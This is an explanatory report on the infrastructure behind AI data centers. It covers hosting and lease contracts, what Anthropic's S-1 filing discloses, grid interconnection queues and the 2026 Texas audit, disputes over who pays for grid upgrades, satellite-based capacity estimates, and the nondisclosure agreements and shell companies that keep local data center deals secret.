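Later deals may have changed all three. The figures also don't include the terms that matter most here: the monthly price, the minimum payment if OpenAI uses less than it reserved, and the conditions under which either side can leave. Investors do know which of Anthropic's large contracts are payable regardless of use, and that SpaceX can end its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice.

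More is public about the length of the leases. Oracle's lease at Abilene runs for 15 years, and OpenAI's at PORTS-Pike runs for 20. A tenant with a 20-year lease has much more to lose from a hostile county than one that can leave in three months. It may also be better able to make long-term promises to that county.

In September 2026 a dispute over a planned campus in New Mexico, which was supposed to provide computing power for OpenAI, directly affected a contract. Oracle cited force majeure, a clause that excuses a company from an obligation because of events outside its control. Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that opposition from environmental nonprofits and regulatory setbacks had complicated Oracle's efforts to secure power for the campus. Having Oracle as the public face of the project may have protected OpenAI's reputation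 in New Mexico, but it did not protect OpenAI's supply of computing power. How the companies will divide the losses is not public.

### What Anthropic tells investors about opposition

Anthropic treats opposition to data centers as a threat to its business. According to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, the company wrote in its S-1 that opponents had become better organized and now coordinated across jurisdictions, and that its public profile might draw particular attention to projects associated with it. It also expects regulators to be less helpful if people believe its activities raise utility costs or harm the environment.

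Anthropic's remark about its public profile is the most relevant to the theory of blame. If Anthropic believes that its name attracts opponents, it has a reason to let a host's name appear first. But the S-1 is weak evidence that Anthropic acts on this, because companies list almost anything that could go wrong, since shareholders may sue over a risk they left out. The list is good evidence that Anthropic's managers and lawyers know about the opposition, but we can't infer from it how large they think the threat is, or whether it influenced any particular deal.

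Other risk factors concern Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell computing to Anthropic while competing with it. They could put their own needs first when capacity is short, and could learn about Anthropic's plans from what it orders. Anthropic also warns that its other facilities might not be able to make up for the loss of a large site, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. A county that closed one very large site could therefore hurt Anthropic, even though Anthropic rents from several companies and may never have dealt with the county.

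Anthropic's data centers are also geographically concentrated. Most are in the United States, which exposes the company to moratoriums, and it says this is partly why it is expanding abroad. Several of its recent US deals involve Texas. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists a $50 billion partnership with the infrastructure company Fluidstack for sites in Texas and New York, a $35 billion agreement with Lambda in Nueces County, and a $9.1 billion agreement with Riot Platforms in Rockdale. A change in Texas policy could affect all three deals, regardless of who owns the buildings.

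SpaceX, which hosts Colossus, initially told its investors less about the environment than its tenant did. Raimonde reports that SpaceX's S-1 did not mention climate change and that the company added water scarcity as a risk only in an amendment.

### The pledge on electricity costs

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers. It also promised to bring new power generation online and to use less electricity when demand peaks. Where new generation isn't available, it said it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raised prices, and cover that amount.

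Anthropic said only that it was still exploring approaches for capacity leased from existing data centers. This is a large gap for a company that rents so much of its compute. Colossus 1 appears to be in this category. The cloud contracts are harder to classify because Amazon, Google or Microsoft may serve Anthropic from a mix of old and new buildings.

A practical reason to treat existing sites differently is that the owner has already connected the building to the grid, so Anthropic may have no new upgrade to pay for. A new tenant can still affect other customers' bills by using more power than the previous user, or by filling a site so that its owner has to build another. Working out these effects requires data on the site's electricity use before and after the tenant moved in, which the host and the utility usually hold.

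The pledge may also lead residents to object to emissions, because a company can limit its effect on the grid by building its own power plants. The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had made a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, although Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is correct, people living near the generators may care more about the exhaust than about their electricity bills.

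A voluntary pledge may also matter less over time. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. Binding rules on who pays would apply to the host's connection regardless of who rented the chips, so they would close the gap at any site they covered.

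### Who answers to residents when the user is a tenant

The host usually holds the permits, buys the electricity and makes any agreement with the county about taxes or noise. The tenant can insist on quieter cooling or cleaner power before it signs a contract with the host, or it can choose a different site. But residents are not parties to that contract and normally can't enforce it.

A short contract makes this worse. Anthropic could make a ten-year promise to the neighbors of Colossus and still leave in spring 2027, and SpaceX would have no duty to keep the promise unless it had agreed to. Laws and Susskind advise settling in advance who is responsible for later problems, so this is easiest to do with the building's owner, who will still be there. But the owner may be a company that few residents have heard of, with large debts and only one major customer.

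As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has one formal duty beyond its contracts: it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. People who live next to a data center devoted to Anthropic's work might reasonably count as affected. However, Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders with a sufficiently large holding sue over whether the directors struck this balance, so neighbors without shares cannot.

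### What the filings leave out

The published documents are incomplete, and companies revise them. Anthropic's table of contractual obligations was empty in its first confidential draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing of October 26. IBTimes UK described the missing total as redacted, but National Law Review treats it as not yet filled in, which fits better with Anthropic publishing the total a week later. Journalists had to estimate the total in the meantime, and several of the figures in circulation date from that week.

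Many of the numbers are also upper limits. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for "up to" 5 GW, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). If Amazon delivers all 5 GW, that is about $20 billion per gigawatt over the decade, but if it delivers half, the price per gigawatt doubles. Tom's Hardware notes that the S-1 gives no capacity in gigawatts. Readers therefore can't convert Anthropic's $900.9 billion into a number of data centers or an amount of electricity.

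Which contract terms become public depends partly on luck. SpaceX's filing disclosed the $1.25 billion monthly price for Colossus months before Anthropic's filing came out, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out. SpaceX happened to be selling shares that spring. Many site developers and landlords have no publicly traded shares or bonds, so they never have to describe their contracts to investors this way.

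Securities law also serves investors, so local effects appear in these documents mainly as risks to the company. Blaine Townsend of the asset manager Bailard told Raimonde that he wants companies to give "a real accounting of environmental and social externalities" as well as risk factors written to protect them from liability. The published terms of the SpaceX deal include the monthly price and the notice period, but not how much of Colossus 2's electricity Anthropic uses or how many hours the site's turbines run.

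## What grid records, permits and satellite images show about staged capacity

Contracts seldom show where a company's computing capacity will be located or how much of it has been built. Land records, permits, grid data and satellite images are better evidence of both, because a site developer can't build hundreds of megawatts without filing applications and moving a lot of earth.

### From a land option to running chips

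Site developers usually take six steps, although some overlap or change places. The times are rough and vary by state and utility.

| Step | What it costs to hold | Usual time | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land option | A fee to the landowner, small compared with the price of the land | Months to a few years | Often none until a deed or notice enters the county's land records |
| Rezoning | Application fees, lawyers, engineers | Several months, longer if people object | Application, hearing notices, site plan, minutes |
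| Interconnection request | Study fees, and a deposit or guarantee for each megawatt | Months to years | Totals for the whole queue, often without customers' names |
| Power contract or on-site plant | Minimum payments to a utility, or the price of turbines | Months for approvals, years for new lines | Cases before the utility regulator, air permits |
| Building with power but no chips | Interest, taxes, minimum power bills | Often a year or more | Building permits, images of roofs, substations and cooling equipment |
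| Chips, in phases | Payments on equipment that loses value quickly | Weeks to months per phase | More cooling equipment, company announcements |

A land option gives the developer the exclusive right to buy or lease a plot at an agreed price for a set period. If the developer can't secure a tenant or power, it loses little more than the fee, but the landowner may have kept the plot off the market for years. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) warns landowners that a place in the grid queue does not guarantee development, and advises them to consider how long the exclusivity lasts.

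A place in the queue is also cheap compared with a data center. Most large users in Texas had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026 to enter the first round of a new grid study, or $25 million for a 500 MW project, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion for 340 MW, or about $38 million per megawatt including chips. By these figures, the security is about 0.13 percent of the cost of the finished site.

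Microsoft's behavior in 2024 and 2025 fits this pattern. It had signed binding preliminary agreements for more than 5 GW, and its land holdings grew 44 percent in a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*. It then stopped signing leases and froze 1.5 GW of its own planned capacity. It kept preparing land, which is cheap to hold, but stopped or delayed the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment.

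The first public hearing usually comes with the rezoning, before the developer has spent most of the money. If residents object then, the developer can still withdraw at little cost, so early commitments may do less to lock in a project than the theory suggests. A project in an old factory may not need rezoning, however. SpaceXAI put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux building, and Epoch AI estimates that the first 35 MW of chips were there less than four months after construction began.

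Data centers that generate their own power may never enter an interconnection queue, so the queue omits some real projects, and it also includes many that nobody will build. *White House wins pledge from tech firms* (Buntz, 2026) cites Cleanview's count of 46 planned data centers that would supply their own electricity. Together they account for about 56 GW, or roughly 30 percent of all planned US capacity. One developer that couldn't get conventional turbines ordered $1.25 billion worth from Boom Supersonic, which had never sold a power generation product.

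### Why queues overstate demand

In August 2026 ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, was evaluating more than 474 GW of connection requests. Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* that over 1,800 projects were seeking connections and that data centers accounted for roughly 90 percent of the requested power. The requests, which would add to existing demand, total more than five times the state's record hourly demand of 91 GW, set on July 22.

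National projections make the total look even less plausible. In 2024, Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, projected that all US data centers would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours a year by 2028, an average of 37 to 66 GW (cited in Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*). The data centers in the Texas queue alone have asked for about 427 GW.

A developer that needs one site may apply for several and keep whichever gets power first. Several developers may also apply hoping to win the same tenant. If an AI company that wants 1 GW asks three developers for offers, and each developer applies for 1 GW at two sites, the queue grows by 6 GW, although the company will use only 1 GW. Developers also tend to request the most power a site might ever draw, and the site may take years to reach that level or never reach it.

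The separate queue for power plants held about 1,312 GW of generation and 749 GW of storage at the end of 2025, according to Mughees and colleagues, who caution against treating proposed capacity as available supply. Even a state with spare generation may lack a line or substation that can serve a particular campus.

Projects that nobody builds can still cost households money. In some regions, utilities pay generators a reservation fee based on forecasts of future demand. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, notes that projected AI demand can therefore raise bills before any data center exists. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., sets these fees through auctions. Its independent market monitor estimated that data center demand added $29.4 billion to the cost of four auctions, according to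 Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*. Much of that demand is real, and households do not pay all of the added cost. But people can have reason to resent data centers even if none is ever built in their county.

### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas to audit every data center in the interconnection queue before approving any more connections. Developers must report their expected power and water use, cooling technology, tax incentives, plans for noise, light and traffic, and all ownership and controlling interests. Projects that do not disclose this information could lose grid access, as Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

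ERCOT was about to reform its queue by studying requests of 75 MW or more together, starting with a group called Batch Zero, but the order forced it to postpone this. It planned to verify information from about 250 to 300 large users in that group and finish the audit by December, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Batch Zero therefore includes at most about a sixth of the 1,800 projects. The security payment may have kept some of the others out, but early projects might also have failed to meet ERCOT's information requirements.

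The pause does not cover projects under construction that already have approval to connect, or projects that generate their own power and don't need the grid. It may also not apply in the about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. The exemption for self-powered projects gives developers in a hurry another reason to generate power from gas on site.

The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand, about a tenth of the queue, and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026). That cost is up to $300,000 per megawatt, six times the security that developers had just put up.

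Doubtful projects in a queue can evidently delay sound ones, since a developer with a signed tenant and county support had to wait alongside developers with neither. It is less clear how much the projects' anonymity contributed to the delay, because the governor also wanted to protect grid reliability and water supplies. The audit may not end that anonymity, because a list of owners would identify whoever controls a site but might omit an AI developer that only rents chips there.

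### How deposits and minimum payments sort projects

Deposits make a developer pay for each place it holds in the queue. Under draft Texas rules, a large project that withdraws must cover the utility's costs so far and gets back only 20 percent of its remaining security. If the security was $25 million and the utility had spent $5 million, the developer would recover $4 million, and the other $16 million would benefit electricity customers. The potential loss discourages weak applications, but also gives a developer without a tenant a reason to stay in the queue and hope for one. Texas may allow larger refunds to shrink the queue.

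Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has proposed that data center projects pay £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. At $1.30 to the pound, that is 6 to 19 times the Texas security.

Minimum payments, which work like the take-or-pay terms in hosting contracts, protect other customers after a utility has agreed to serve a site. In March 2026, seven companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, promised to pay for the power infrastructure serving their data centers on this basis. The promise is voluntary, and the White House, which announced it, set up no way to check compliance, according to Grist's *Data centers are straining the grid*. State rules are more useful. Grist reports that more than 30 states have proposed or adopted measures that make large users cover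 added infrastructure costs and the risk that they abandon their projects.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) June 2026 orders apply the same ideas to the regional grid operators. The orders mainly concern new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). The operators had until August 17 to answer but could ask for more time. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026).

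FERC wants to discourage speculative requests and stop costs from shifting to other customers. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) reports that FERC seeks a standard agreement for PJM under which large users would bear the costs and risks of the network upgrades they need. FERC also wants new services for customers who agree to limit their grid use under certain conditions. National Law Review's *FERC “Show Cause Orders” Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026) adds that FERC thinks operators should be able to complete their studies in 60 to 90 days. Faster studies could also reduce speculation, because a developer would have less reason to apply years before it has a tenant.

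Requiring developers to put up money is a crude way to test whether a project is real. A rich company can hold several places in the queue that it may never use, while a small developer with a customer may struggle to find $25 million. The federal orders also leave retail terms to the states and do not apply to ERCOT, the grid with the 474 GW queue.

### Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton

A developer can have a site, a famous tenant and government support and still fail to get power. In 2025 the neocloud Nscale announced a £2 billion AI data center in Loughton, Essex, that would start with 50 MW and 23,040 Nvidia chips and could grow to 90 MW. British ministers promoted it as a major part of their plans for domestic AI infrastructure.

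Nscale expected to open the site in 2027, but in March 2026 it was still a scaffolding yard. UK Power Networks, which owns the local grid, reportedly told Nscale that enough power would not be available until the early to mid-2030s. Microsoft pulled out in autumn 2026. It had been the only publicly announced customer, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*.

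Microsoft told ITPro only that the decision "relates to a single site". The Telegraph, which broke the story, did not give a reason, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale data center deal in UK*. A delay of three years or more seems a sufficient reason to leave, but tenants can also use a delay to get out of a deal they no longer want. Microsoft allegedly did this in 2025, when analysts thought it had reserved too much capacity, according to Capacity Media's *Microsoft ditches more AI data centre leases as spending bubble looms*.

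The withdrawal did Microsoft little public harm. Microsoft continues to work with Nscale in Norway, Portugal and the United States. Nscale must find another tenant and power source while it prepares to sell shares. It has larger deals elsewhere. Anthropic agreed in August to spend $45 billion at Nscale's West Virginia campus, and the two companies were discussing a second building there, with 460 MW, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal*.

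Speculative projects may have lengthened the wait at Loughton. Britain had 315 data center projects waiting for connections, with a combined demand of 73 GW, compared with peak national demand of about 45 GW, according to Financial Times figures in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages*. But we can't tell from the total alone how much sooner Nscale would have got its power in a shorter queue.

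None of these accounts lists local opposition as a cause. But to outsiders, a project abandoned for lack of power looks much like one that residents stopped, because in both cases the tenant leaves and the land stays empty. Counting every abandoned project as a victory for its opponents would therefore misclassify this one.

### Who pays for the grid

Evidence on whether data centers raise other people's bills is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. If they do, a company can remove one reason for opposition by paying the full cost; otherwise, paying more would change little except perhaps people's opinion of the company.

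In a study published in *Nature Energy* on November 9, 2026, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University compared who caused new grid costs with who paid them. The study covers four large US grids between 2020 and 2025 and includes roughly 4,000 data centers, some already built and others only planned. Annual transmission spending on those grids rose from $2 billion to $34.2 billion, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). The researchers linked $8.25 billion of the 2025 total to data centers. Data centers paid $3.12 billion of this, or 38 percent, and other customers paid $5.13 billion, according to Kantra in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*.

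The researchers blame formulas that divide costs according to past electricity use. A data center that hasn't opened has no past use, so existing customers pay for lines that a utility builds for it. The formulas also apply across state borders, so people in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help pay for upgrades linked to data centers in Virginia. Residents of a county that refuses every data center may still pay for upgrades linked to data centers elsewhere.

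The study also estimates that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by about 15 percent in Virginia, 17 percent around Dallas–Fort Worth and 20 percent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. It finds no clear increase in New York. Household bills rise by a smaller percentage because they also include the cost of delivering the power.

All these results depend on estimates of what utilities would have built, and what power would have cost, without data centers. Accounts of the study also leave unclear how much of the data centers' shortfall households paid. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that the unpaid $5.13 billion fell "largely on residents", while Kantra writes only that households bore a substantial share. According to CBS News, households caused just under $3.5 billion of the transmission spending but paid more than $16 billion. Even if they covered the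 data centers' entire shortfall, most of this excess of about $12.5 billion must have had another cause.

CBS News and Kantra also describe a 76 percent figure about rural households differently. CBS News reports that some rural and lower-income residents had cost increases 76 percent larger than those of urban residents. Kantra writes that the share of rural households spending over 6 percent of their income on energy rose 76 percent more than the urban share. Kantra's version is more specific and probably closer to what the researchers measured, but it does not mean that rural bills rose 76 percent more.

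Charging data centers for their transmission lines would offset only part of the rise in household electricity costs. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models an increase of 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for households, or about $177 a year at average US consumption. About 68 percent of the increase comes from wholesale prices and 32 percent from transmission charges. Leaving data centers out of the formula for sharing transmission costs raises the total increase to 1.87 cents. The model does not recalculate wholesale prices after adding new lines, although the lines might lower those prices.

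The industry replies that large customers can lower other people's bills by sharing a utility's fixed costs. Suppose a utility has $1 billion of fixed costs a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so that each one carries 10 cents of fixed cost. What happens when a data center asks for another 2 billion depends on what the utility must build:

- If it has enough spare capacity, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents.
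- If it has to spend another $300 million a year and everyone shares the bill, the cost rises to 10.8 cents.
- If it spends the $300 million and the data center never opens, the remaining customers pay 13 cents.

The last case is the main danger of building for staged capacity, and a minimum payment protects customers if it happens. More realistic modeling by the Brattle Group and the Energy Systems Integration Group gave a similar range of outcomes. Adding one very large customer cut other customers' rates by around 6 percent in some scenarios and raised them by roughly 9 percent in others, according to Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. The result depended mostly on spare capacity, whether the new customer turned up as promised, and the rules on what it paid.

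The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI, commissioned the consulting firm E3 to review more than ten studies. The Coalition's *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026) reports that E3 found no historical evidence that data centers were raising residential costs under existing rates. The Coalition published this finding in May, six months before the Cornell study, and stands to benefit from it. Even so, E3 attributed about half of the recent rise in PJM's capacity prices to data center growth.

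Other research gives the industry some support. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centers modestly lowered average US retail electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. A preliminary study by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania covers 385 data centers and 42 utilities from 2020 to 2025. It finds a small increase in residential electricity prices of $1.70 per megawatt-hour, or about $18 a year for an average household, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*.

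That study also found price increases linked to colocation centers, which provide space or infrastructure to other companies, but no discernible increase from the large technology companies' own data centers. If this holds up, third-party hosting, which hides the AI developer's name, may also be worse for local bills. But the two kinds of site may differ in location, contracts or their utilities' spare capacity, so it is too early to blame the hosting itself.

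These findings conflict less than they seem to. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, before the costs that dominate the Cornell study. A data center could also pay too little for its own power lines and still lower the average rate by buying a lot of electricity. Residents might then be right that the company isn't paying its share, even if their bills are slightly lower.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site

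Epoch AI combines permits and company disclosures with a model of the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the site has to remove, so the number and size of the cooling units outside set a rough limit on how much computing equipment can run inside.

At Colossus 1, the estimate changed as evidence came in:

| Date | Evidence | Estimated IT power |
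|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Company statements about 150,000 Nvidia H100 and 50,000 H200 chips | 278 MW |
| July 2025 | Another 30,000 chips, of the newer B200 type | 340 MW |
| September 2025 | Images show some chillers gone and a third substation not yet connected | 268 MW |
| November 2025 | Epoch AI expects the third substation to be working | 340 MW |
| February 2026 | Images show only cooling towers in use, and cables from the substation to the building | 340 MW |

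The drop of a fifth in September reflected Epoch AI's assumption that fewer chips could run, because the site had lost some of its visible cooling while it was changing systems. Chips had not necessarily been removed. The November increase was also partly a guess, though images supported it three months later.

The number of chips at a site can't be calculated from its power alone. By Epoch AI's figures, the older chips at Colossus 1 need about 1.4 kilowatts to do the work of one H100, while the B200s need about 0.8. The site's 340 MW could therefore support the equivalent of about 245,000 H100s with only the older chips, or about 417,000 with only B200s. Epoch AI estimates 276,000, based on Elon Musk's disclosure of the mix. When no company discloses the chips at a site, estimates of its computing capacity are much less certain than estimates of its power.

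When Anthropic announced its deal in May 2026, it gave the site's capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. These figures roughly match Epoch AI's 340 MW and the 230,000 chips in earlier reports. The match is a useful but not fully independent check, because the owner probably supplied both chip counts.

### Tenants and workloads

Satellite images could not have revealed Anthropic's arrival at Colossus 1. Images from June 15, 2026 showed no major change there since February, apart from some solar panels. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user because of the announcement, and only assumes that the company had started work there by June 1.

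Outsiders can generally tell from grid records, permits and satellite images that a site exists, roughly how much power it can use and whether it is growing. Permits may also show the number of generators and how much pollution they are allowed to emit. These sources don't normally identify a tenant, and a hyperscaler can move customers between sites without changing anything visible from outside.

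Learning what the tenant runs is even harder. Mughees and colleagues describe how a large training run draws nearly full power for days or months, but can drop toward a quarter of that within seconds and recover just as fast. Power use for inference follows users' daily and weekly habits. A utility with detailed measurements might therefore be able to distinguish training from inference. Dominion Energy, the utility in northern Virginia, traced a persistent oscillation on its grid to one data center campus. But the public rarely sees such measurements, and they would not show which model was running or what anyone was using it for.

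Outsiders can often find out enough to challenge an air permit. But a resident who wants the AI developer to pay for quieter cooling needs the developer's name, and usually has to wait for a company or public official to disclose it.

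## What public records show about secrecy in local deals

Local officials often know for months that somebody plans a data center but can't tell residents because they have signed an NDA. Most of the evidence on these agreements comes from public-records requests by journalists, residents and two researchers in Virginia. It is good evidence of who signed what and when, but much weaker evidence of how common NDAs are nationally and whether they help projects get built.

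### How a project stays hidden

In March 2025 a man who would not give his name offered the Grosser family of Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for their 250-acre farm on behalf of a "Fortune 100 company". *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) reports that the family would have had to sign an NDA to learn the project's purpose, timeline and size. They refused, but 18 of the 20 landowners who received offers agreed to sell if the project went ahead. The county's industrial development authority administers these contracts, so the sellers deal with a public body without knowing who the buyer is.

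The county attorney signed an NDA too. A neighbor and NBC News requested records of the project and received none, because Kentucky exempts records about a business's possible location from disclosure until someone has disclosed the business's interest. The project's power demand still became public through records of the East Kentucky Power Cooperative, which mention a new customer with a data center load of 2.2 GW by 2031.

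| Device | What it hides | From whom | Usually until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land option or conditional purchase | The planned use and the buyer | Other landowners, rival bidders | A deed or zoning application becomes public |
| Intermediary buyer | The company that is paying | Sellers, sometimes officials | The company takes title or announces itself |
| Shell company | The company behind an application | Residents, reporters, some council members | An announcement or a leak, sometimes after approval |
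| Code name | That the project is a data center | Anyone who reads agendas and minutes | An announcement or a records request |
| NDA with officials | Whatever the company treats as confidential | Voters, other governments, sometimes colleagues | The NDA expires or the company consents |
| NDA between site developer and tenant | The tenant | Officials as well as residents | The tenant consents, possibly long after approval |

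Companies usually combine several methods of secrecy, such as shell companies, code names and NDAs. In Rosemount, Minnesota, Meta worked through a company called Jimnist LLC, local officials called the data center "Project Bigfoot" for more than a year, and an NDA kept the city from naming Meta. The city rezoned the land without saying publicly that it was for a data center, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025).

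Secrecy can also keep other officials uninformed. Pima County, Arizona, was under an NDA about an Amazon project just outside Tucson. Tucson's leaders say they heard about the project late, although the city's utilities would have had to supply its water and power. County supervisor Matt Heinz told Kainz that he learned the NDA applied to him when the developer's spokesperson accused him of breaking it.

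### What an NDA covers

An NDA can hide that a project is a data center, who will use it, how much water and power it needs, or what the public will pay toward it. Companies can disclose some of these facts and keep others secret. Microsoft had an NDA with Becker, Minnesota, but bought the land there under its own name. The site developer Oppidan published estimates of energy and water use for its Minnesota projects, but its NDA with North Mankato kept the city from naming the technology company that might move in.

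In Boyce, Louisiana, residents at a June 2026 town hall knew that Applied Digital was building a data center, and the state had announced that the first phase would draw 300 MW. But the company and local officials would not release the environmental study, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*.

The usual NDA wording doesn't separate these facts. Amazon's agreements with Stafford County, Virginia, cover "all nonpublic information relating to Amazon" that Amazon designates as confidential or that an official should reasonably consider confidential, according to Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*. In Farmington, Minnesota, five city leaders signed an NDA whose scope includes utility capacity and service requirements. They signed it more than six months before residents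 heard of the project, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Farmington residents couldn’t get answers about a proposed data center* (2025).

If residents know which company will use a site, they can find out how that company behaved elsewhere. Water and power figures let them judge the effect on their wells and bills. Sometimes the developer hasn't chosen a user when it seeks approval. The lawyer for a project in Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, said that several possible users were interested and that the developer would choose one after approval. Even under a disclosure rule, a developer can't name a tenant it hasn't chosen, but it could still state the most water and power the site would use.

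An NDA probably cannot legally keep government records secret. Don Gemberling of the Minnesota Coalition on Government Information argues that only state or federal law can make public data confidential in his state. Larry Padora, a county commissioner in Pennsylvania, signed an NDA after his solicitor told him it would be unenforceable. The only secret he learned was that Amazon would use the site, which he says everybody knew once the deed was on record. Yet he didn't disclose Amazon's role until the company's announcement, according to Huangpu's *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*. So an NDA may keep an official quiet even if no court would enforce it.

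Many NDAs also slow records requests. Documents that NBC News obtained require local governments to disclose as little as the law allows and to warn the company first so that it has a "reasonable opportunity to prevent disclosure".

### How common NDAs are

The most complete count of local nondisclosure agreements comes from Virginia. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his student Viktor Newby sent freedom-of-information requests to every locality in the state with a proposed or existing data center. They found at least one nondisclosure agreement with a data center company in 25 of 31 localities (81 percent), according to the university's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

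The figure of 25 out of 31 counts localities, so a county with ten projects and a single NDA counts once. Several news reports wrongly describe it as 25 of 31 projects, or even 25 of 31 officials. Some of the agreements may have little to do with data centers. The only NDA that the city of Fredericksburg provided was a 2018 agreement with Amazon for a project that apparently never happened, and the research team noted that some of Amazon's NDAs might have been for warehouses. Bonds nevertheless thinks 25 is probably too low, because officials may not class every agreement as a public record.

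Journalists have made similar counts elsewhere. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* covers the large projects pending in the state in January 2026.

| Inquiry | Cases covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Mary Washington | Every Virginia locality with a proposed or existing data center | NDAs in 25 of 31 |
| Minnesota Star Tribune | Every Minnesota city with a known proposal | NDAs in 8 of 12 |
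| Wisconsin Watch | Seven major Wisconsin projects | NDAs in 4 |
| Kainz, for NBC News | More than 30 proposals in 14 states, with no stated method of selection | NDAs and apparent shell companies in a majority |
| Michigan Public | NDAs signed by Louisiana elected officials since early 2024, for all types of project | At least 54 |
| Huangpu | NDAs that Spotlight PA obtained from Pennsylvania officials | At least 8 |

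These results can't be averaged into a national rate because one inquiry counts localities, another cities, and another projects, and the Louisiana and Pennsylvania figures have no total to compare them with. NBC News may have picked proposals that people were already complaining about, which would make NDAs look more common than they are. On the other hand, the Minnesota inquiry could only cover publicly known proposals, and those still secret are probably the most likely to have an NDA.

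Anyone who asks only the city can also miss agreements. Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage have a $15 billion project, told Wisconsin Watch that it had signed no NDA. But OpenAI's partners signed two confidentiality agreements with a state economic development agency for a Wisconsin project, presumably the same one (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*).

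The dates in the records are more informative than the totals because they show what officials approved before the public knew. In February 2024, Menomonie, Wisconsin, signed an NDA with Balloonist LLC, a shell company that had already signed one for Meta's project in Beaver Dam. Two months later, the city council changed a land-use ordinance so that "warehousing" included data centers. The city announced the $1.6 billion project 15 months later, in July 2025.

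But the mayor put the project on hold two months after the announcement, and in January 2026 the council reversed the definition.

Officials can keep a project quiet without an NDA, as they did in DeForest, Wisconsin, where a ban on NDAs would have changed nothing. Village staff were planning strategy with the site developer QTS by March 2025, seven months before they announced the project. The village planner discussed with QTS when to seek approvals, and acknowledged that it would be difficult to seek them without disclosing any details.

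### The developers' case

Developers keep deals secret partly to hold down land prices. Data center developers will often pay much more than other buyers, and Neila Wilson of Visa told an industry conference that the price "goes up exponentially" once the seller knows who is coming, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. Secrecy saves the developer money at the expense of the landowner, who may be a constituent of the official who signed the NDA. This reason no longer applies once the developer has options on all the land it needs.

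Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition says that companies also don't want their rivals to know where they are going or how fast. The size and opening date of a site could reveal a lot about an AI developer's plans. But Stacie McDonald, who helps developers communicate with residents, told Saxena's conference audience that NDAs also keep competing towns from learning which properties a developer is considering. That helps the developer bargain, at the towns' expense. Annie Harala, a Minnesota county board chair who signed an NDA for a project in Hermantown, now says that the agreements pit counties against each other and that she would probably not sign another.

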